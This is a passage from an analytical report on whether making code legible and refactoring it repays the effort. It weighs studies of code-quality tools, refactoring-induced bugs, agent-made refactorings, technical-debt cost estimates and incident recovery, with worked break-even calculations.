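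SonarQube may also be a poor measure of legibility, since many of its rules concern minor conventions. In Borg and colleagues' *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, SonarQube's main maintainability rating matched developers' judgements only slightly better than chance, and at its normal setting it did worse than chance at identifying the bad files. It rated some tiny files poorly that the developers considered maintainable. That comparison comes from a competitor of SonarQube, but the paper also cites independent work by Lenarduzzi and others that found SonarQube the least precise of six tools. The study is therefore good evidence that fixing every SonarQube warning is a poor way to prevent faults, but weaker evidence on whether code that people find clear has fewer faults.

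*Moderately Mighty* (2025), a study of whether code measurements can predict an app's popularity, reports that most studies find smells harmful to maintenance, while some find little or no effect. Sjøberg and colleagues had complained that many studies ignored length, and a count of studies can't settle the question if many of them share that mistake. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) improves on the earlier CodeHealth studies by registering its hypotheses in advance, but it measures the tokens used in AI code review rather than human effort.

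### What these figures would save

The worked example assumed that legibility saves four hours per change. On Tornhill and Borg's averages, a change that takes 10 hours in a healthy file takes 17.8 in a file in the middle category, if working hours rise in proportion to elapsed time. The four-hour saving is therefore right if legibility accounts for about half of the 7.8-hour difference, and code length, harder tasks and other causes account for the rest. If legibility accounts for only a fifth, the team needs about 19 changes a year to break even instead of 7.5.

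Better names save less time but may also take much less time to produce. If developers understand code 14% faster, and understanding takes up 58% of their time, as Xia and colleagues found, good names save about 50 minutes on a ten-hour change. At 12 changes a year, with the example's survival and discount rates, a team could spend up to 26 hours on naming and still save time overall.

A whole company would save less than one might expect from the headline figure of 124%. In the 40 codebases that Borg and colleagues studied in 2023, 84.5% of changes were to healthy files, 14.5% to files in the middle category and 1% to the worst. Even if poor code caused the entire difference in time, and a company could make every file as quick to change as a healthy one for free, it would save about 11% of its development time. Companies that don't buy tools for measuring code quality may have worse code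 and more to gain. The estimate leaves out any benefit from improving files that already score 8 or more, which should bring the largest gains according to the 2024 follow-up.

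## Whether cleaning up existing code repays the effort

Even if good code takes little work to maintain, turning bad code into good code can take more work than it saves. Before tidying old code, somebody has to work out what it does, which takes longest in the code that most needs tidying. Afterwards they have to check that it still does the same thing. If this extra work doubles the time needed to make the worked example's billing module legible, from 80 hours to 160, the team has to make 15 changes a year to break even instead of 7.5.

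### One refactoring, step by step

Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues, in *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, describe a mistake in ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams. Its developers moved part of a long method into a new one called `findNamespace`, a refactoring known as Extract Method. In the process they swapped two instructions. From then on, a new diagram appeared in the program's list of diagrams but was not selected. This invented Python version shows how a swap could do that:

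```python
# Before
def add_diagram(project, kind):
    owner = project.selected_item or project.root
    diagram = Diagram(kind, owner)
    project.tree.add(diagram)
    project.tree.select(diagram)

# After
def find_owner(project):
    return project.selected_item or project.root

def add_diagram(project, kind):
    diagram = Diagram(kind, find_owner(project))
    project.tree.select(diagram)
    project.tree.add(diagram)
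```

The programmer first reads the whole method to decide which lines belong together, then checks which values those lines use or change, because the new method has to receive and return them. Moving the lines takes seconds with a good editor. The bug appears when the programmer rearranges the remaining lines so that the code selects the new diagram before adding it to the tree. If the tree ignores requests to select something it doesn't yet contain, the diagram stays unselected.

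A test that only checks whether the diagram exists would still pass. Without a test of the selection, people can only find the problem by using the program or reading the change. A reviewer sees many moved lines that should all behave as before. Anyone who was editing the old method also has to merge their work with the new version.

*A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2012) surveyed 328 Microsoft engineers who had mentioned refactoring in their notes on changes. The engineers estimated that they spent about 13 hours a month on refactoring and did 86% of it by hand. When asked about risks, 77% mentioned new bugs or broken features. One engineer wanted a better tool for checking refactorings rather than for making them.

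### The Windows refactoring

Through the survey, Kim and colleagues found a team that had spent years restructuring Windows. The team's architects wanted to reuse parts of the system in other products and let teams work without breaking each other's code. They mapped the dependencies between binaries, the program files that make up Windows, and assigned each binary to a layer. They then split or replaced binaries and blocked changes that violated the layering.

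The researchers compared Windows Vista with its successor, Windows 7. Dependencies increased overall, but the most refactored quarter of binaries gained only 39% as many neighbours (binaries they share a dependency with) as the average modified binary. Most binaries also had fewer defects in the six months after Windows 7's release than in the six months after Vista's. The drop was 12.2% larger in the most refactored quarter than in the average modified binary, so if defects fell by 50 in the average one, they fell by about 56 in a heavily refactored one.

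This is a modest gain, and it might have other causes, such as more experienced developers. The team's own branches accounted for only 1.27% of all changes to Windows 7, so the work was probably small relative to the project. But the researchers did not report its cost or whether later changes took less time, so nobody can calculate a return from their figures. The team also built tools and policed other teams' changes, which an ordinary cleanup does not include.

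In studies of this kind, random variation can easily look like improvement. Suppose 100 equally good modules each average ten defects a year, with random variation. The worst ten in any year will average about 16. If a team refactors those ten, they will probably return to about ten defects each the next year even if the refactoring achieved nothing. This effect, called regression to the mean, is a less likely explanation for the Windows result, because the team chose binaries with many dependencies and did not concentrate on those with many defects. The researchers also compared the refactored binaries with other modified binaries over the same period.

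### How often refactoring introduces bugs

Bavota and colleagues examined 12,922 refactorings in 63 releases of three Java programs. For each later bug fix, they found the last change to the repaired lines and counted it as the probable source of the bug. About 15% of refactored classes had a probable bug source in the same release as the refactoring. In about a dozen releases, refactored classes were significantly more likely than others to have one. In more than half of the releases, the researchers traced no bugs to any class, so they could not compare refactored classes with others.

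The method could not show whether the refactoring and the mistake were part of the same change. Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020), in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, therefore repeated the study commit by commit in 103 projects. Commits that include refactoring tend to be large, and large commits introduce more bugs. Even after they adjusted for size, the odds that a commit led to a later fix were 2.29 times as high if it included refactoring.

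Much of this link comes from other work in the same commits. In the 100 newly added projects, the median odds ratio was 2.13 when the refactoring and the later fix only had to affect the same file, but 1.13 when they had to affect the same lines. The researchers then read 384 fixes to previously refactored lines and blamed the refactoring in 38% of them. In about another 18%, the bug already existed and the refactoring had only moved it.

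The risk depends heavily on what the programmer does:

| Refactoring | What it does | Odds of a later fix, relative to commits without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract Subclass | Moves features that only some objects need into a specialized class | 2.07 |
| Extract Class | Moves part of a class into a new one | 1.65 |
| Extract and Move Method | Turns some lines into a method in another class | 1.52 |
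| Extract Method | Turns some lines into a method in the same class | 0.86 |
| Rename Variable | Changes a variable's name | 0.65 |
| Rename Method | Changes a method's name | 0.54 |

Improving names is therefore fairly likely to repay the effort. Reorganizing a system's classes is riskier, but it may be the only way to let programmers ignore most of the code.

### Experiments with little or no gain

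Controlled experiments avoid the problem of unusual modules, but the ones on refactoring have been small. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Refactoring* (Wilking, Khan and Kowalewski, 2007), 12 students each wrote a game for a small electronic device. Every 20 minutes, a program prompted half of them to refactor their code and the other half to document it. The researchers later deleted random lines and timed the repairs. The refactoring group was slightly faster, but the difference was not significant. It showed no advantage when adding features, and the extra work of refactoring seemed to cancel out any benefit.

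The experiment had six people per group, too few to detect a modest gain. The students also repaired programs they had written themselves, so they needed clear code less than a stranger would. Nearly all of them were new to refactoring, and they refactored at times set by a timer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about an experienced programmer tidying a confusing module for colleagues.

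*Effects of Refactoring on Productivity in Relation to Code Understandability* (Ammerlaan, 2014) came closer to that situation. Ammerlaan refactored parts of a large accounting system at Exact, a Dutch software company, and gave professional developers small tasks in either the old or the new code. Some refactorings made the code easier to understand, and others made it harder. Ammerlaan suggests the developers were used to long methods and had trouble following code that jumped between many short ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2015), based on the same work, describes this as a possible short-term penalty for changing a familiar style.

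The penalty could disappear as developers get used to the new style, but short tasks can't show whether it does. Developers also tended to write better solutions in the clean code, a benefit that completion times don't measure. The larger gains in speed came from the automatic tests that accompanied some of the refactorings. If a company's work speeds up after a cleanup, tests added during the cleanup may therefore be the cause.

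### Why reviews do not settle the question

Researchers have studied refactoring for decades, and Kaur and Singh (2019), in *How does Object-Oriented Code Refactoring Influence Software Quality?*, set out to survey all the research on its effects. But many of the studies measure the code instead of the work people do on it. Digkas, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2020), in *Can Clean New Code reduce Technical Debt Density?*, review several and find mixed effects. In one, refactoring worsened measures of how well the code was organized. In another, of more than 29,000 refactorings, 65% improved such measures and the rest left them unchanged. Di Penta and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, but report that 55% improved the measures and 10% worsened them.

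These measures can also improve without making anyone's work easier. ADTmag's *Study Questions Code Refactoring* (2015) reports that two Sri Lankan researchers found no improvement in code quality except on a "maintainability index". Such an index is calculated from the code, so a better score doesn't prove that maintainers work faster. Removing code smells may not save time either, since Sjøberg and colleagues found that most smells had no clear effect on effort once they controlled for file length.

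### Refactoring by coding agents

Coding agents could make cleanup more worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in 1,613 open-source Java projects. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits. The researchers studied in detail the 3,907 commits (26%) in which the agent described some kind of cleanup in its commit message and the code changes included at least one refactoring.

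Variable renames made up 7.6% of agents' refactorings, compared with 3.3% of people's in an earlier study. Otherwise the mix was similar. About 52% of agents' refactorings and 55% of people's were "high-level", but this category covers any change that affects how other code refers to a class or method, including a new name, so the figure doesn't show that agents redesigned systems.

The median agent commit left the number of code smells unchanged, but the average number fell because a few commits removed many. Refactorings that changed both a method's interface and its contents shortened classes by a median of about 15 lines, though some of those lines may have moved to other classes. Removing duplicated code was the main purpose of only 1.1% of the agents' commits, compared with 13.7% for people. That comparison is weak because a language model classified the agents' commits, whereas the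 human figure comes from a survey of Microsoft engineers.

These agents mostly made shallow edits, with occasional larger cleanups. The commits date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have become far more capable since. People may also have asked for shallow edits. Renaming may still help readers, since clearer names sped up debugging in Schankin and colleagues' experiment, but counts of code smells don't measure that benefit.

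Project maintainers merged 87% of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes) in Horikawa and colleagues' sample. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of human ones. Accepted changes may still have taken time to check. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of agents' pull requests needed fixes after review. In their own data, over a third of the refactorings were in commits that didn't count as deliberate refactoring, usually because the message didn't mention any. Reviewers of such commits have to separate the harmless rearrangement from the intended change in behaviour.

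Neither study measured reviewers' hours or the cost of later maintenance. Using an agent to refactor lowers the break-even point only if it reduces the cleanup effort proportionally more than it reduces the savings on each later change. In the worked example, suppose an agent cuts the human effort of cleaning up the billing module from 80 hours to 20. If each later change still takes four hours less, the team breaks even at about two changes a year instead of 7.5. If the agent's edits are so shallow that they save only one hour per change, the break-even point is 7.5 again.

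### When refactoring is likely to pay

The best time to clean up code is just before making several changes to it. In Fowler's example, five days of cleanup save two days on each similar feature, so by the third feature the cleanup has saved more time than it took. A programmer about to add a feature has to understand the code anyway. In Xia and colleagues' data, understanding code took 58% of working time. If it takes the same share of a 160-hour cleanup, and the feature would have required all of that understanding, the cleanup adds only about 67 hours. The break-even point then falls from 15 changes a year to about 6.3. Many engineers already work this way. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 57% of the responses indicated that refactoring was prompted by immediate needs rather than uncertain long-term benefits.

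Combining the two jobs in one commit makes mistakes harder to find, so Horikawa and colleagues recommend keeping them separate. If the code has no tests, they should be written before the refactoring begins. Writing them takes extra work, but they can catch mistakes in later changes as well as in the refactoring.

Large reorganizations need a stronger reason than untidiness, because they carry more risk and developers who knew the old layout have to learn a new one. The Windows team had a stronger reason, since it wanted to build other products from the same parts.

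Teams can also leave old code alone and write new code more carefully. Digkas and colleagues found in 27 open-source projects that cleaner new code can lower technical debt per line. If a program of 10,000 lines needs 100 hours of repairs, and its developers add another 10,000 lines that need 50 hours, the debt falls from 10 hours per 1,000 lines to 7.5. But the total rises to 150 hours, and anyone who changes the old half will find it as confusing as before.

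## How much technical debt costs, and how far the estimates can be trusted

A company deciding how much to spend on clearer code usually wants to know how much extra work its technical debt causes in total. Timesheets don't record this, because it is the difference between the hours a change took and the hours it would have taken in a better system. Researchers have tried to estimate it by asking developers how much time they waste, adding up repair times with static-analysis tools, and modelling how fast a team would work without debt. These methods measure different things. Pfeiffer also reports in *Searching for Technical Debt* that what counts as debt differs among practitioners, researchers and tools.

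### Asking developers

For *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (2019), Besker, Martini and Bosch surveyed 43 developers at six companies twice a week for seven weeks. Each time, the developers reported what share of their working time they had wasted because of technical debt since the last survey. The average was 23.1% and the median 17%. Six developers reported losing more than half their time, and the company averages ranged from 18% to 52%.

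Asking about the last few days is less prone to memory errors than asking about work in general. Besker and colleagues also describe an earlier one-off survey of 258 practitioners, whose estimates of the waste averaged 36%, though it included people in other roles. They then repeated the regular surveys with 47 developers at a German company, who reported on one major task a week and put the waste at 28.5%. Those tasks took only about 58% of their time, so the figure doesn't cover the whole week.

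The two sets of surveys produced fairly similar totals for wasted time but differed on which activities it was linked to. In the first set, wasted time rose most with extra testing. At the German company, it rose most with extra time spent analysing code and hardly at all with extra testing.

People often quote a much higher figure, 42% of developers' time, which Tornhill and Borg repeat in the opening lines of *Code Red*. It comes from *The Developer Coefficient* (2018), a survey of more than 1,000 developers in five countries by the payments company Stripe and the pollster Harris. The survey asked how many hours a week developers at the respondent's company "waste on maintenance", and gave bad code, errors, debugging, refactoring and modifying as examples. The average answer was 17.3 hours in a 41.1-hour week, or 42%. But even the clearest program needs debugging and modifying, so this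 is closer to an estimate of all maintenance than of technical debt.

Stripe also asked how long the average developer spends "addressing" technical debt, and the average answer was 13.5 hours a week, or 33% of the working week. Stripe's best-known claim, that bad code costs $85 billion a year, is based on 3.8 hours a week, which is exactly the difference between this answer and the one about wasteful maintenance. Stripe therefore seems to have counted maintenance that respondents considered wasteful, but not technical debt, as time lost to bad code.

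### Why wasted time is not the same as savings

Even Besker's more careful figure doesn't measure how much time a company would get back by removing its debt. Developers could count extra refactoring they did before adding something new, which is principal because it removes some of the debt. The survey also counted problems with tests, infrastructure and requirements, most of which clearer code would not fix.

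Some of the reported waste may be ordinary maintenance, which even a clean system needs as it ages. When Besker and colleagues discussed the results with the developers, one said it was natural to waste 25% of their time and thought it reasonable to spend that long maintaining old code.

Suppose a developer reports nine wasted hours in a 40-hour week, close to Besker's average, and that two of those hours went to refactoring, two to unreliable tests and servers, and one to work any system would need. Clearer code could save the other four hours, or 10% of the week, but the company would first have to pay for the cleanup.

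Developers can also underreport the time they lose to technical debt. Someone who has never seen a clear version of a module can't know how much sooner they would have understood it, and may regard all the time they spent on it as normal. Xia and colleagues found that professionals spend 58% of their time understanding programs, so the unreported loss could be large.

### How SonarQube counts minutes

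SonarQube calculates its estimate from the code, without asking anyone. It raises an "issue" each time the code breaks one of its rules, and version 7.5 had more than 500 rules for Java (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019, *The Technical Debt Dataset*). According to *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020), each rule has a formula for the time needed to fix a violation. Usually this is a fixed number of minutes. For overly complex code, it is five minutes plus one for every point of complexity above a limit, so if the limit is 15, a function that scores 27 adds 17 minutes to the estimate.

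SonarQube adds up these minutes and calls the total the system's technical debt. It also calculates a debt ratio by dividing the total by the estimated time needed to write the system, assuming 30 minutes per line. A 10,000-line program therefore counts as 5,000 hours of work, and 100 hours of repairs give it a debt ratio of 2%, however long the programmers took to write it.

These figures cover only the principal, which is the time SonarQube estimates the repairs would take. SonarQube doesn't estimate how much time developers lose while the violations remain. It labels violations by severity, where a "major" flaw can greatly affect developers' productivity and a "minor" one can affect it slightly, but it doesn't convert these labels into hours. A five-minute repair might save a team an hour every month, or never save any time.

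In Gupta's *Cost of Technical Debt*, Sonar, the company that makes SonarQube, presents repair time as an annual cost. It estimates that technical debt costs a million-line project $306,000 a year, equivalent to 5,500 hours of repairs. Those hours may well recur each year if developers keep adding violations, but the estimate excludes any time lost when debt slows other work. The repair hours are also only about 1% of the 500,000 hours needed to write a million lines under SonarQube's assumptions.

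### Testing the minutes

In *On the Accuracy of SonarQube Technical Debt Remediation Time*, Saarimäki, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019) asked 65 novice developers to remove violations from 15 open-source Java projects, and found that SonarQube generally overestimated the repair times. Its estimates were most accurate for "code smells", which are violations of SonarQube's own maintainability rules and differ from the smells in Sjøberg's study. They were least accurate for bugs.

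Lenarduzzi, Mandić and colleagues (2020), in *How long do Junior Developers take to Remove Technical Debt Items?*, ran a similar test with 185 students in Finland and Serbia, who repaired projects they had written. Only 11 of the 26 Finnish teams supplied usable data. On average, their repairs took at most half the time SonarQube estimated, and in some cases a twentieth. However, 19 of the 104 kinds of violation they fixed took longer than estimated, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that students never needed more than half the estimate. The Serbian teams removed nearly 500 violations in about 20 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes each.

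An employee repairing a stranger's code would probably need longer than the students, who already knew what their programs did. The students may also have chosen the quickest change that would clear SonarQube's warning. Still, a problem that someone can fix in two and a half minutes is unlikely to delay maintainers for days. SonarQube would not detect that nobody had written down why the invoice program drops part of a month.

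Engineers don't always think a tool's warnings are worth acting on. Digkas and colleagues recount that in 2009 Google asked its engineers to spend a week resolving warnings from a static-analysis tool, and they fixed only 16% of them. Engineers' response seems to depend on when the tool reports an issue. Google's developers considered 74% of the issues real problems when the tool raised them at compile time, but only 21% of the changes it suggested for code they had already checked in.

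### Violations and the time tasks take

If violations slow work down, tasks should take longer in code that has more of them. Lenarduzzi and other colleagues tested this in a 2021 study of tasks recorded in Jira. Tornhill and Borg quote the team's conclusion that it had "not found evidence" that either a single violation or a larger number affected lead time.

Lead time is the time from when a change is requested to when it is finished, including any wait in the queue. If a request waits 20 days and then takes two days of work, bad code that doubles the work raises the lead time from 22 days to 24, or 9%. An effect that small is easy to miss when queues vary by weeks. The study is therefore weak evidence that violations are harmless, but it is evidence against using violations to predict when a task will be done.

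Tornhill and Borg instead counted time only from the start of work, and found much longer development times in bad files. But they also replaced SonarQube's rules with CodeHealth, so we can't tell which change explains the different result.

### Comparing a team with its debt-free self

The most direct approach is to estimate the interest on technical debt as the difference between actual and ideal effort. This requires a figure for ideal effort, which is the work a team would do, or need to do, without the debt.

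*A Preliminary Model for Managing Technical Debt in an Agile Environment* (2026) expresses the interest on technical debt as lost speed. The model starts with the amount of new functionality a team would deliver in each sprint (a short working period of fixed length) if it had no technical debt. A second number sets how strongly debt reduces that speed.

For example, suppose a team delivers 16 units of functionality per sprint and would deliver 20 without debt. The interest on its debt is four units, or 20% of its potential output. But the 20 is an assumption, because nobody has seen the team work without debt. With the same code and the same actual output, the interest would be 11% if the team's debt-free output were 18 units, and 33% if it were 24. A precise-looking result from such a model can therefore depend mostly on the debt-free output it assumes.

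### Google's attempt to measure debt automatically

Google has a lot of data on both its code and its engineers' opinions, so it was well placed to test whether a tool could find the debt that people complain about. Since 2018, its quarterly survey has asked engineers how much unnecessary complexity and technical debt hinder them. *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (2023) describes how Google's researchers sorted the complaints into ten categories, including poor documentation, missing tests, abandoned code and unfinished moves to newer technology.

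They then tried 117 metrics as early warnings of three of these: code that had deteriorated, teams that lacked the necessary expertise, and migrations that were due or under way. For instance, many "TODO" notes might indicate deterioration, and a large share of code written by people who had left the team might indicate a lack of expertise.

No single metric predicted engineers' answers. The linear models, which look for a straight-line relationship between a metric and those answers, explained less than 1% of the variation. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns, did better. Over 80% of its warnings were correct, but it found only 10% to 25% of the problems engineers reported. Such a model could suggest where to start a cleanup, but a manager couldn't conclude from a lack of warnings that a system was in good condition.

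The researchers suggest that good metrics may not exist for some kinds of debt, because engineers judge a system against a better one they can imagine. Their example is a project written entirely in Python 2, an old version of the language. The project has no debt if Python 2 does everything the team needs and nobody is pressing the team to switch. Once the company prefers Python 3, the same files need a migration. A tool that examines only the files would detect no difference, unless somebody had programmed it to account for Python 3.

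This explanation also helps with the models of ideal effort, which need somebody to specify the ideal. But Google's result could have other causes. The researchers mostly used metrics they already had and tested only three of the ten categories. The survey is also noisy for small groups. Google invites a third of its engineers each quarter and about a third of those reply, so a team of 100 may produce nine or ten answers.

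Google reduced the complaints more successfully than it predicted them. It introduced training, guidance for managing debt and tools that detect problems such as outdated documentation. The share of engineers who said that debt or complicated code hindered them moderately or worse then fell substantially, the largest shift in five years of the survey. Most now report little or no hindrance. Google had no comparison group, though, and the campaign may have changed how engineers think about debt as well as how much they have. The researchers give no figure for the hours saved.

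### What to put into the lifetime calculation

Across a whole company, clearer code could remove interest equal to roughly 5% to 25% of development time, with 10% as a reasonable starting point. The upper end comes from taking the averages in Besker's two sets of surveys almost at face value. The lower end applies if most of the reported waste is ordinary work, repayment of principal, or trouble unrelated to the code. The 10% matches the example of the developer's week above and is close to the 11% maximum saving calculated earlier from CodeHealth data. Stripe's 42% is too high because it includes maintenance that any system needs.

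These percentages probably include some time spent finding and fixing bugs. Anyone who uses them in the formula for yearly benefit should therefore leave out the ordinary cost of defects, to avoid counting part of it twice.

For the billing module in the worked example, which takes 80 hours to make legible, the range has these consequences if each change takes ten hours:

| Interest as a share of working time | Hours saved per change | Changes needed per year to break even |
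|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 60 |
| 10% | 1 | 30 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 12 |
| 40% | 4 | 7.5 |

At the company-wide average of 10%, the module would need 30 changes a year, four times as many as in the original example. But the rate differs greatly between modules. If a quarter of the company's work accounts for all of that interest, the rate there is 40%, and each change again saves four hours, as in the original example. A company can therefore use the 5% to 25% range to set an overall budget, but it needs its own records of where people lose time to decide which modules to clean up.

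## How understanding a system speeds recovery when it fails

The calculations so far mostly cover the hours programmers spend changing code. Understanding a system also matters when it breaks, because customers may be unable to use it until someone restores it. The formula for yearly benefit included a lower chance of serious failure, but not faster recovery, which reduces the damage from each failure.

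An outage has four stages: detection, diagnosis, repair and checking. Allspaw (2021), in *Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents …but aren't often recognized*, takes a similar sequence from a 1991 NASA memorandum. At every stage, responders rely on a mental model, their working picture of how the system behaves. Suppose an outage lasts an hour and costs $1,000 a minute:

| Stage | Minutes | What the responder has to know |
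|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | What normal behaviour looks like |
| Diagnosis | 40 | Which faults could produce these symptoms |
| Repair | 10 | What else the repair will affect |
| Checking | 5 | Which readings should recover, and how soon |

If clearer code shortens diagnosis by a quarter, the company saves 10 minutes, or $10,000. Making the billing module legible took 80 hours, or $8,000 at $100 an hour. With the same survival and discount rates as before, the company recovers that sum if it saves $3,000 a year, which requires about one such outage every three years. For an internal tool whose outages cost $10 a minute, saving $3,000 a year would require 30 outages a year.

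Both assumptions are doubtful. *The Howie Guide*, a post about investigating incidents, notes that there is no true figure for what an outage costs, partly because customers whose payments fail may come back later. Clearer code may also save much less than a quarter of diagnosis time. If responders spend half of the 40 minutes reading code, and clearer code cuts that time by the 14% that Schankin and colleagues found for better names, the saving is less than three minutes. The module would then need about one outage a year to repay the work.

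### Three failures in the STELLA report

*Winter storm STELLA*, a 2017 SNAFUcatchers report by David Woods and colleagues, came from a workshop where engineers from several companies compared failures they had contained.

In one incident, a server took minutes to respond to even the simplest typed command. Engineers found nothing wrong with it, the other servers or the network, and a backup server soon slowed down too. The cause was Logstash, a separate program that collected the server's log messages. It had almost stopped accepting them, so they piled up. This would normally have mattered little, but the company had also installed a program that recorded every command its engineers typed. Each command had to wait while that program tried to write to the blocked log, and the commands engineers typed to investigate added to the backlog. They didn't consider a cause outside the server until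 late in the response. A map of which programs wait for which others might have helped them, but better names inside any one program wouldn't have helped much.

Another failure began when someone changed the instructions for building a single test server, mistakenly believing this couldn't affect other machines. An automatic process then started installing an incompatible version of the Apache web server on several hundred of them. The engineers recognized the problem quickly but took several hours to undo all the effects, partly because some of their monitoring tools also depended on Apache. The site stayed up because the update process happened to be broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

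In the third case, a build-and-test service stalled. The team restarted it, deleted machines and raised limits before suspecting a message queue run by an outside supplier. The supplier said nothing was wrong, but the team moved to a new queue anyway, and the service recovered.

SNAFUcatchers describe engineers as working above a line, with the running system below it. Engineers see only screens, logs and the results of the commands they type, and they infer the rest from their mental models. These models are always incomplete and partly wrong, and they go out of date as the system changes. The report uses the name "Woods' theorem" for the generalization from experience that any one person's model of a system rapidly becomes less accurate as the system grows more complex.

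Even partial models helped the responders form several explanations, test them quickly and revise their understanding as they went. The responders also judged it much riskier to intervene when they didn't know the cause. So during an outage, legibility helps mainly by letting someone learn an unfamiliar part of the system quickly. The report can't show how much time this saves, because the companies chose the cases themselves, all three responses succeeded, and nobody compared them with responses in clearer or more confusing systems.

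The workshop also introduced the idea of dark debt, a weakness in how parts of a system interact that nobody notices until it causes a failure. SNAFUcatchers argue that spectacular failures come from dark debt rather than technical debt, and that refactoring can't target dark debt in advance. But they define technical debt as something programmers recognize before they create it, which excludes the debt that Cunningham's team discovered only as its understanding improved. They also point out that companies had already used careful design, code review and testing on the systems that failed. Such precautions therefore don't catch everything, but clearer dependencies could still make these failures rarer or shorter.

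### Cook on complex systems

Richard Cook, a physician, wrote *How Complex Systems Fail* about patient safety, but engineers apply it to software. Cook argues that complex systems always contain many small flaws and run partly broken, kept going by backups and by people who compensate. He rejects the search for a single root cause because a catastrophe requires several flaws to combine. Clarifying one confusing part can still be worthwhile, because if every flaw in the combination was necessary, removing any of them would have prevented that accident.

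Cook also warns that once people know how an accident ended, the signs leading up to it look more obvious than they were. A postmortem, the analysis written after a failure is repaired, is therefore weak evidence that confusing code was to blame, because the people writing it already know where the fault was. Fixes made after an accident can also add complexity, which makes the next failure harder to understand.

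### How engineers look for a fault

Allspaw's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), reconstructs an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, during the 2014 holiday shopping season. According to a 2020 summary of the same title, the team behind Etsy's personalized homepage had just begun a lunchtime talk about the feature when reports arrived that it was failing.

The engineers first looked for a recent software change that matched the problem. When they found none, they considered any cause they could imagine, choosing whatever came most easily to mind, such as a recent failure or a memorable one with similar symptoms. The first step needs only a list of changes, but the wider search depends on what the responders know, and a vivid memory can mislead them. When the engineers changed code to fix the problem, they relied more on colleagues' review than on automated tests. Such a review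 works only if a colleague can understand the change within minutes. This is one of the clearest ways that readable code could shorten an outage, though the evidence comes from a single case.

Diagnosis also takes time because several people have to share what they know. In *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire studied the effort this coordination takes in 62 incident responses at four organizations. According to SNAFUcatchers, a newly arrived expert may speed up the diagnosis, but somebody has to stop diagnosing to explain what has happened so far. A system that is easier to follow would shorten that interruption if it meant experts needed less explanation.

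### Why recovery times don't settle the question

A company could try to measure the benefit of legibility by comparing its mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average length of an outage, before and after a cleanup. Courtney Nash, who runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) of more than 10,000 public incident reports, argues in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that this average is close to meaningless. Most incidents are short, but a few last far longer, and people often disagree about when an incident began or ended.

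A few long outages can raise the average recovery time enough to hide a real improvement. Suppose a company has nine 20-minute outages and one 10-hour outage in a year, for an average of 78 minutes. The next year, clearer code makes every outage a quarter shorter than it would have been, but by chance two of the ten are long. The eight short outages last 15 minutes each and the two long ones last seven and a half hours each, so the average rises to 102 minutes and recovery appears to have got slower.

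Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, simulated an imaginary product that shortens every incident by 10%. For most companies, average incident length often fell by much more than 10%, or did not fall at all. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, had run similar simulations at Google and also found such averages poorly suited to making decisions. Even if the standard deviation of incident lengths is no larger than their average, which is optimistic for such skewed data, a company needs roughly 1,500 incidents before a change and 1,500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% drop. The busiest of the three companies in Google's study had 609 incidents in 2019, according to counts reproduced by Nash, so it would need about five years of records, and much else about the company would have changed in that time.

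Shorter outages aren't necessarily cheaper either. *The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID)*, a summary of the VOID's 2022 findings, reports no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity. The worked example's fixed cost per minute therefore makes sense only for outages that do similar harm. According to the summary, taking time to learn from incidents makes the next one smoother. Nash believes that companies that study their incidents have an advantage but admits having no data to prove it.

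Some companies still use the average. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes for MTTR, but also a target of bringing more than 80% of serious incidents under control within 30 minutes. One very long outage barely affects the second figure. A better test of legibility would be to time engineers as they fix the same simulated fault in a clear version and a confusing version of one system.

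### Monitoring and rollback instead of legible code

If nobody can understand a large system, a company might do better to buy good monitoring and a quick way to undo changes. *Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026) gives this view some support. Hochstein, who responds to outages for a living, says that nobody understands the whole of a modern system, and that the aim during an outage is to restore service, not to find the cause. Responders therefore roll back recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging.

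Suppose a company has ten one-hour outages a year, and a new rollback system would end six of them after 15 minutes, saving 270 minutes. Clearer code that takes 10 minutes off every diagnosis would save 100 minutes by itself, but only 40 once rollback handles those six. The company should probably buy rollback first, which makes legible code less valuable for recovery. In practice, though, the outages that rollback can't fix may be the hard ones, where diagnosis takes hours and understanding the system better saves more than 10 minutes.

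Rollback doesn't help if the cause isn't a recent change. In all three STELLA cases, the weaknesses had existed for weeks or months before something set them off. The tool that performs the rollback can also fail. SNAFUcatchers describe a company that changed its website up to 20 times a day and considered a failure of its deployment system a worse emergency than an outage, because the company could no longer release fixes. Undoing a change without understanding it can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital in 2012.

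Monitoring has a similar limit, because people usually set it up to watch for problems they expect. It also makes a system's behaviour easier to understand, so it is partly a way of making the system legible. Automatic recovery doesn't remove the need for people either. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examined 189 incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them. The share is probably lower for failures in general, since companies seldom publish reports about faults that a machine fixed before anyone noticed.

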